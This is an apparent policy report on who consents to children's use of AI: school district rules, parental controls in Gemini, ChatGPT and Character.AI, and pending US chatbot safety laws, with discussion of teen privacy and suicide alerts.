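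Moms for Liberty's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in K-12 Education* leaves the main decision to each parent. A school may not require or allow a pupil to use AI without written consent, so a pupil whose parent doesn't respond can't use it. Each year, the district must send a notice listing the tools, their vendors, the data they collect and their purpose. It must not penalize pupils who opt out or deny them core instruction. The consent requirement covers all AI, including machine learning and predictive analytics, so it would apply to the older adaptive math programs that Florida's rule does not cover.

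The superintendent must approve each tool before use, but the policy sets no standard of evidence for approval, and the notice to parents doesn't have to include how often a tool is wrong. This makes it the clearest example of families doing the vetting. The policy is stronger on data, since a school needs separate written consent for each use of a child's voiceprint or facial recognition. It also requires human review of automated placement decisions, which would help Tessa, the Florida eighth grader whom software placed in remedial algebra.

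In May, the National Parents Union (2026) launched a tool for parents, not a draft policy for school boards. It explains what AI should and shouldn't do in schools, suggests questions for principals, and helps parents send messages to officials. It tells families to expect "explicit, informed consent" before a school introduces AI. Requiring explicit consent means silence can't count as agreement, but the launch announcement doesn't specify who must sign or what happens to a child whose parents don't.

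| | Who decides | If the parent is silent | If the district does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairplay | The district, for everyone | No effect | The ban lapses after five years |
| Parabola Center | The district, tool by tool | No role in the overview | The tool stays out |
| Moms for Liberty | Each parent, once the superintendent approves the tool | The child is left out | The tool stays out |
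| National Parents Union | Each parent | Presumably the child is left out | Parents press for a policy |

These approaches are easier to combine than their supporters' politics suggest. A district could require independent evidence before offering any tool, then ask parents about the ones that passed. Parents would have fewer forms to read, each for a tool that someone had already tested. A pupil's own refusal has no effect under any of the four approaches.

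### What parents were asked

If a district decides for everyone, parents' main influence is over the decision itself, but few have had any. In the National Parents Union's February survey, which Harding and colleagues cite, most parents said that nobody had asked for their views, though 79% wanted a part in decisions. In most of Bellwether's own interviews, researchers, district leaders and parents' groups described AI as a growing concern that most families hadn't yet made a priority.

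The pauses show that organized parents can change a policy. Hundreds testified against New York's March draft, and in Los Angeles parents who had come to demand a moratorium rewrote their speeches at the podium to thank the district for one. Yet Keri Rodrigues, president of the National Parents Union, complained that New York had promised parents a say but that they "got a policy handed to them after the fact". Both can be true, because the parents who testified aren't a random sample. People interviewed by Harding and colleagues thought the backlash against classroom technology came disproportionately from richer and better-educated families. In Washington, DC, according to one parents' organizer, many Black and lower-income families are still trying to get a reliable laptop and an internet connection.

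Harding and colleagues recommend giving parents a larger role as the stakes rise. They say a school should tell families when teachers draft lesson materials with AI. It should consider asking for consent, or sharing the decision, when pupils use a tool directly or when a tool affects special education, mental health support or sensitive information. This is sensible, though they acknowledge that the field has no established best practices yet. They also say a district that must act fast should explain whether its decision is temporary and how families can influence the next one. New York explained both, but Los Angeles did so only after imposing its block, since its own board members hadn't heard of it.

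### What pupils were asked

New York gave pupils a minor role. The city says that students' comments in the spring helped shape the policy, and its Technology in Schools Coalition, the advisory group that will report in April, includes students. Jo Anne Simon, a state assembly member who met pupils testing the pilot tools on the day of the announcement, said they wanted to think critically and didn't want AI to hand them answers. Students also belong to the coalition that campaigned for a moratorium. In Los Angeles, pupils mostly got to react after the district had imposed its restrictions. EdSource's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) found that students and education experts were divided about them a month later.

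Some smaller districts near Los Angeles sought community input earlier. ABC Unified posted its draft AI guidelines online for comment and holds a community discussion every quarter, according to Márquez Rosales (2026). Anaheim Union High School District rebuilt its AI working group to include students and families, and asked them what its draft framework had missed and what they feared. It also had students, parents and teachers label uses of AI red, yellow or green. When the group discussed using a chatbot to explain a medical test before a doctor's appointment, some chose green because it would help people without easy access to a doctor, and others chose red because of privacy. They ended up discussing whether asking the question without uploading the lab report might satisfy both sides, an option that a yes-or-no form would not have produced.

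In July, 98 high school students representing all 50 states spent three days in Boston writing a national framework, the most detailed proposal from pupils. Langreo (2026) reports in *Students Created a National AI Policy Framework* that it would let students refuse to use AI for an assignment and do an alternative one. Administrators would have to publish opt-out procedures, consult the whole community before drafting a policy and review the policy every year. The students wanted parents to have the right to know how their children's classes use AI. They found the provisions on parents the hardest to write, partly because schools have no authority over the home.

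These teenagers wanted schools to teach them about AI and let them say no, and they proposed neither a ban nor a parental veto. Ninety-eight students at an event about AI aren't a representative sample of teenagers, and one of the hosts, Day of AI, supplies AI tools and lessons to schools. All of the students were too old for New York's moratorium to cover. They admitted they hadn't considered who would pay for the training they proposed.

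Pupils' right to refuse would fit easily into New York's pilots, where they use a tool for less than an hour a week and a teacher could set other work. Los Angeles still has time to ask its pupils before it writes a policy. Its AI committee has four more meetings scheduled between December 9 and April 7, but all are at 10 a.m. on Wednesdays, when pupils are in class.

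## Chatbots at home: parental controls and the teenager's own say

New York and Los Angeles control school accounts, but a pupil can still use a chatbot on her own phone at home, without a school board's vetting or a teacher's supervision. The company sets the default and decides what to tell parents about the account and whether a teenager can overrule them. Google, OpenAI and Character.AI have handled this very differently, and all three have changed their rules since the spring of 2025.

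### Gemini for children under 13

In April 2025 Google emailed parents who supervise a child's account through Family Link, its parental control app, to announce that children under 13 would soon get the Gemini app. In the email, quoted in 9to5Google's *Gemini app coming soon to kids, parents can manage with Family Link* (2025), Google warned that Gemini makes mistakes and asked parents to remind their children that it "isn't human". According to heise online's *Google makes Gemini chatbot accessible for children under 13*, the rollout was to begin on May 5, and the recipients included the parent of an eight-year-old.

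TechYes reports that children could turn Gemini on by themselves, while a parent who objected had to turn it off. Under this opt-out rule, a parent who missed the email about it might learn of the chatbot only once the child was using it. That May, Fairplay and the Electronic Privacy Information Center objected and asked the FTC to investigate. They argued that an email and an off switch were not enough, because COPPA requires a parent's verified agreement before a company collects a young child's data.

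Google could answer that parents agreed when they set up the account, since its *Family Link Disclosure for Parents of Children under 13* warns that a child's account gives access to services not designed for children, including generative AI. But then a mother who created an account so her son could watch videos would also have agreed to whatever Google adds later, and her permission would mean very little.

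The rule is now the reverse. Google tells parents that they must turn Gemini on in Family Link before a child under 13 can use it. They get an email when the child first activates it, and they can turn it off at any time. Google doesn't describe any way for parents to read the child's conversations. The company doesn't offer Gemini on supervised accounts in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

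In August 2026, twelve-year-old Nora would have needed her father's agreement to use Gemini at home, but she could have found it beside her assignments in Classroom without anyone asking him. The home rule is better for a child her age. It still relies on parents to explain the risks, because Google's filters are imperfect and its advice that children shouldn't confide in Gemini is addressed to parents.

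### ChatGPT and the linked account

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, after parents sued it over their son's suicide. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, a parent sends an invitation and the teenager has to accept it. Teenagers can also invite a parent.

In August 2026, OpenAI added a separate version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the system automatically moves users to this version if they give an age in that range or if it estimates that they are under 18. The teen version has stricter limits on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders, reminds users to take breaks, and is meant to avoid romantic language and any suggestion that it has feelings. Because these protections are on by default, they also reach teenagers whose parents have never heard of ChatGPT. They may not be good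 enough, however, as *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product failed in five key areas when Common Sense Media tested it.

A parent who links their account to a teenager's gets some control over the teen version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists current defaults that are mostly permissive. Voice, image generation and connections to health data are on, as is memory in most places. The filter for sensitive content is also on. Quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and study mode, which guides the teenager through a problem, are off until someone turns them on.

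The setting that lets OpenAI use a teenager's conversations to improve its models is also on by default. While the accounts are linked, the teenager can't change any setting the parent manages. Taken literally, this means a fifteen-year-old who doesn't want OpenAI to train on her conversations can't refuse if her mother has left the setting on. She would have to unlink the accounts or persuade her mother to turn it off. Linking is meant to protect her, but here it takes away her choice about how her own words are used. OpenAI could fix this by letting either person turn training off.

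Either person can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does it, the parent is notified and loses both the controls and the safety alerts, but the protections built into the teen version remain. This comes closer to real assent than most of the school rules, because linking requires the teenager's agreement and she can withdraw it. But a parent who pays for the phone can make linking a condition of having one.

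Parents can't read the conversations. If there is a serious concern about self-harm or signs of an eating disorder, they may get an alert after a trained reviewer has looked at the case. They may also get one if OpenAI deactivates the account over conversations about violence. The alert describes the type of concern in general terms.

Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group, tested the alerts in October 2026. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, they set up four accounts posing as 13-year-olds in the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland, each linked to a parent's account. From each teen account, they asked 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The British and Irish parent accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions on suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian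 parent accounts had received nothing when the researchers stopped checking, at least five days after the test. None of the four parent accounts received an alert about eating disorders.

The group also judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful. After researchers pressed ChatGPT for up to 20 more minutes on the others, the total rose to 98. OpenAI objected that researchers don't apply the method consistently across AI products. These tests, like those of Gemini, were designed to find failures, so the figures don't show how common harmful answers are.

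Four accounts are too few to estimate how often alerts fail. But Common Sense Media's testers, who received an eating disorder alert on an account with weeks of history, could discuss suicide or self-harm on new linked accounts for up to an hour without triggering an alert. A parent who has linked an account and received no alerts therefore can't conclude that all is well.

### Character.AI shuts minors out

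Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, many of them made by other users. In late October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by November 25 (Fortune, 2025). Until then, it limited minors to two hours of chat a day and lowered that limit over the following weeks. It also introduced age checks. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, notes that teenagers can still make videos, stories and streams with the characters.

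Parents cannot ask for an exception to the ban, and teenagers cannot opt in. It resembles New York's moratorium, except that the company imposed it on its own customers. The ban is defensible, because it is hard to use settings to make a product safe for a fourteen-year-old when its whole purpose is an absorbing relationship. But a seventeen-year-old who had talked to one character every night for a year lost it within a month, had no say in the schedule, and could move to a companion app with no protections.

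Teenagers can invite an adult to see how they use what remains of Character.AI. The adult must prove that they are an adult, but there is no stated requirement to be a parent. k-ID, an age-checking company that republishes Character.AI's help text, says the adult sees only when and for how long the teenager used the app, and can't set limits. Either side can disconnect, and the adult is notified if the teenager does. In July 2026 Character.AI's safety page still described an older arrangement, according to ConductAtlas' *Teen-Initiated Parental Insights Tool*. That arrangement gave teenagers less privacy, because the report included the characters they used most and a parent had to confirm a teenager's request to stop sharing.

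Character.AI records screen time from the day the account opens, so an adult who connects in December also sees screen time from October. A teenager who agrees to share her screen time from then on may not realize that the adult can also see her earlier use.

| | Default | Who can change it | The child's say | What the parent sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, under 13 | Off | The parent | She can ignore Gemini but can't turn it on | A notice of first use |
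| ChatGPT, 13 to 17 | On, with extra protections | A linked parent, for some settings | She can refuse to link, or unlink later | Settings and occasional safety alerts |
| Character.AI, under 18 | No open-ended chat | Only the company | She can refuse to link or disconnect, but can't undo the ban | Screen time, if she links |

According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, a parent can see the topics a teenager has raised with the company's assistant, up to ten at a time. Meta also bars minors from its AI characters.

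The ban left open what would happen to the conversations minors had already had. In October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy to find a buyer, and *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told users that the company's privacy policy still applied and that they could delete their accounts or export their data. Brinsa reports that an investment fund has since offered $10 million, through a company formed in November, for a package that includes the app and the stored chats. The offer depends on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users again.

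A fifteen-year-old who confided in a Character.AI chatbot in 2024 agreed, at most, to share her secrets with that company. She can delete her account if she learns of a possible transfer of her data in time, but if she does nothing, her secrets could go to a company she has never heard of. A court should require either new consent from users or deletion of their data, at least for minors' accounts.

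### What parents know and what they want

Parental controls work only if parents know that their teenager uses AI. AirDroid's *Is Character AI Safe for Kids?* reports a survey commissioned by Common Sense Media in which 72% of 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used AI companions, and 52% used them several times a month. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026) cites another Common Sense Media survey, in which 64% of parents did not know that their teenager had used generative AI.

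Controls that a parent has to find and set up will miss many families, just as opt-out letters from schools do. This is the best argument for putting the important protections into the default version for teenagers.

Driscoll and colleagues studied what parents would choose if shown realistic conversations. They had a language model write short exchanges between a child and a chatbot, asked four parents to help select believable ones, and showed 12 of the exchanges to 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18. In one, a child asked whether she could climb onto the roof to see the stars better. Most parents worried that the chatbot had missed the intent behind a question. They wanted it to ask what the child meant, correct misunderstandings, and sometimes refer her to a person.

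Most of the 24 parents wanted an immediate alert when a child raised a sensitive subject, which is roughly what OpenAI tries to provide. They also wanted controls that suited the child's age and the family's values. The sample is small, and the parents judged single invented exchanges, not their own child's messages, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of control parents want than of how many want each kind.

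Some parents would like to see everything, but Driscoll and colleagues cite earlier research that gives reason for caution. Children regularly get around restrictions, and those whose parents rely too heavily on restrictions may be worse at regulating themselves later. That research was mostly about phones and social media, but the reasoning applies fairly well to chatbots.

### The teenager who can't tell her parents

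Suppose Maya is fifteen and her stepfather hits her. She asks a chatbot whether what he does counts as abuse. If her mother can read the conversation, her stepfather may read it too. A boy whose family would throw him out for being gay faces a similar risk if he asks a chatbot whether he might be, even if his parents can see only a list of topics.

The case for telling parents is much stronger when a teenager may be suicidal, because parents can lock up medicines, sit with their child through the night and take them to a doctor. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reports on Juliana, a Colorado girl who began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Her case alone can't show how much the chatbots contributed, but parents who read about it will want to be warned if their own child is at risk.

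But telling parents can also stop a child from speaking at all, as the study of adolescents who were promised confidentiality suggested. If ChatGPT sent parents full transcripts, many teenagers would take their questions elsewhere or ask no one.

An alert without a transcript is a sensible compromise, but it goes only to the one parent or guardian a teenager can link to, and OpenAI describes no exception for cases where that person is the danger. Adults can choose a "trusted contact" whom OpenAI may notify if it sees a serious risk of suicide. A teenager should be able to name a second adult in the same way, such as an aunt or a school counselor, and reviewers should be able to alert that person when a conversation suggests trouble at home. The reviewers would sometimes get it wrong, since they have never met the family, but they already make the harder decision of whether to send an alert.

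In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (2026), Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticizes a federal bill for making parental oversight compulsory. He argues that a family in which a sixteen-year-old has earned some privacy would have to follow the same rules as one with good reason to check on a reckless thirteen-year-old.

### Care that minors can agree to alone

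American law has long let minors consent to some medical care without a parent. Every state lets them consent to testing and treatment for sexually transmitted infections, although some set a minimum age and some allow the doctor to tell parents. Many states do the same for contraception. In California, children aged twelve and over can consent to outpatient counseling if the therapist thinks they are mature enough. The therapist must involve a parent unless that would be inappropriate, and the rule doesn't cover psychiatric drugs.

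Lawmakers made these exceptions because they accepted that some teenagers would go without care if they had to ask a parent first, not because they believed teenagers understand infections better than broken arms. That reasoning applies to Maya, whatever one thinks about when children become competent.

The rest of the analogy is weaker because a chatbot lacks a therapist's license, duty of confidentiality, legal duty to report child abuse and ability to see the patient. The company behind it may also keep the conversation and train on it. The medical exceptions give Maya a claim to reach a counselor without her mother's permission, but not a claim to an AI companion. A chatbot can still help by telling her how to reach a counselor. The preamble to the EU's GDPR similarly says that parental consent shouldn't be necessary for preventive or counseling services offered directly to a child, but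 the maker of a general chatbot would struggle to describe it as such a service.

If quiet hours lock a teenager out of ChatGPT at midnight, the lockout screen should still show a crisis line, and parents should not be able to remove it. Companies could add this at little cost.

### Laws that ask a parent and laws that don't

California passed the best-known American law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A company must have a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If it knows a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexual content. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law doesn't require companies to get anyone's consent. Also in October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter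 bill that would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or similar dangers. He feared it would amount to a ban.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. Ambrose, who works at a technology policy think tank, prefers better parental controls and targeted safeguards to bans and age verification. McQue found that companies have tried to write exemptions for some of their main products into state rules.

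The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by Hawley's office. The bill would also make it a crime for companies' chatbots to solicit self-harm or engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors. Civil liberties groups think some of the wording is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. They have a point, since general chatbots can also behave like companions, and a ban that covered them would cut teenagers off from information as well as from a simulated friend.

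COPPA 2.0 would extend the law to teenagers. The Senate passed a version by unanimous consent in March, and The Washington Times (2026) reports that it would restrict the collection of data from 13- to 16-year-olds unless they themselves consent. It is one of the few American proposals discussed here that would treat a teenager's agreement as full consent. Most 13-year-olds could probably weigh a clear question about their data, but they would struggle with a long privacy notice in front of an app their friends already use.

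The House put its own version into the KIDS Act, a package of child safety bills that passed 267 to 117 on June 29. Brooks Pierce's *Federal Online Child-Safety Legislation Gains Momentum* (2026) describes it as extending COPPA to children up to age 14, with new privacy protections up to 17. It therefore seems that a thirteen-year-old would need a parent's permission under the House bill but could consent for herself under the Senate's. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that states could still pass stronger protections, so California's law would probably survive.

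In August, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously advanced bills that would make AI companies offer "family accounts", through which parents manage a child's access to chatbots (Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). ChatGPT currently lets teenagers leave a similar arrangement, and whether they could leave a family account would matter more to them than almost any other provision.

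| Law or bill | Status | Whose agreement counts |
|---|---|---|
| COPPA | In force | A parent's, for children under 13 |
| California's Senate Bill 243 | In force | Nobody's; the company has duties regardless |
| COPPA 2.0, Senate version | Passed the Senate | The teenager's, from 13 to 16 |
| Family accounts | Passed a Senate committee | A parent manages access |
| GUARD Act | Passed a Senate committee | Nobody's; companions are off limits to minors |

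None of the federal bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Record reports that senators have promised to block the KIDS Act because it lacks a duty of care toward minors.

A ban makes sense where almost no informed parent would say yes, as with a chatbot that flirts with a twelve-year-old. Parental permission is more useful where good parents would disagree, such as over whether an eleven-year-old should use a chatbot for homework help. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes a bill that would prohibit romantic interactions with children and also require parental safeguards, which seems better than relying on a ban alone or parents alone.

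### Checking who is a child

All of these rules depend on knowing a user's age. California's law imposes extra duties toward minors only if the company knows that the user is a minor, which gives it a reason not to find out. The KIDS Act's chatbot provisions would also apply if the company "should have known" this. That standard is harder to evade, but critics say it would push companies to check everyone's age.

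Age checks may require adults to show identification or their face before they can talk to a chatbot about something private. They can also get a user's age wrong. ChatGPT estimates age from what it knows about an account. An adult it mistakes for a teenager can verify her age to remove the teen restrictions, but a fifteen-year-old it mistakes for an adult has little reason to report the error.

Courts haven't settled how far lawmakers can go in restricting minors' access to online services. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check ages. The Congressional Research Service notes that, outside that setting, some courts have applied a much stricter test to laws that keep minors off online platforms, because minors have free speech rights too. A chatbot that answers questions about history and biology is very different from a pornographic website, so a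 law that required all users to prove their age before using it would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

If a company requires parental permission, it also has to check that the adult who gives it is the child's parent. Character.AI confirms only that the person is an adult. That is enough for a screen time report, and it lets a teenager choose an adult she trusts. A company that let the same person control her account or read her conversations would need to know much more about who that person was.
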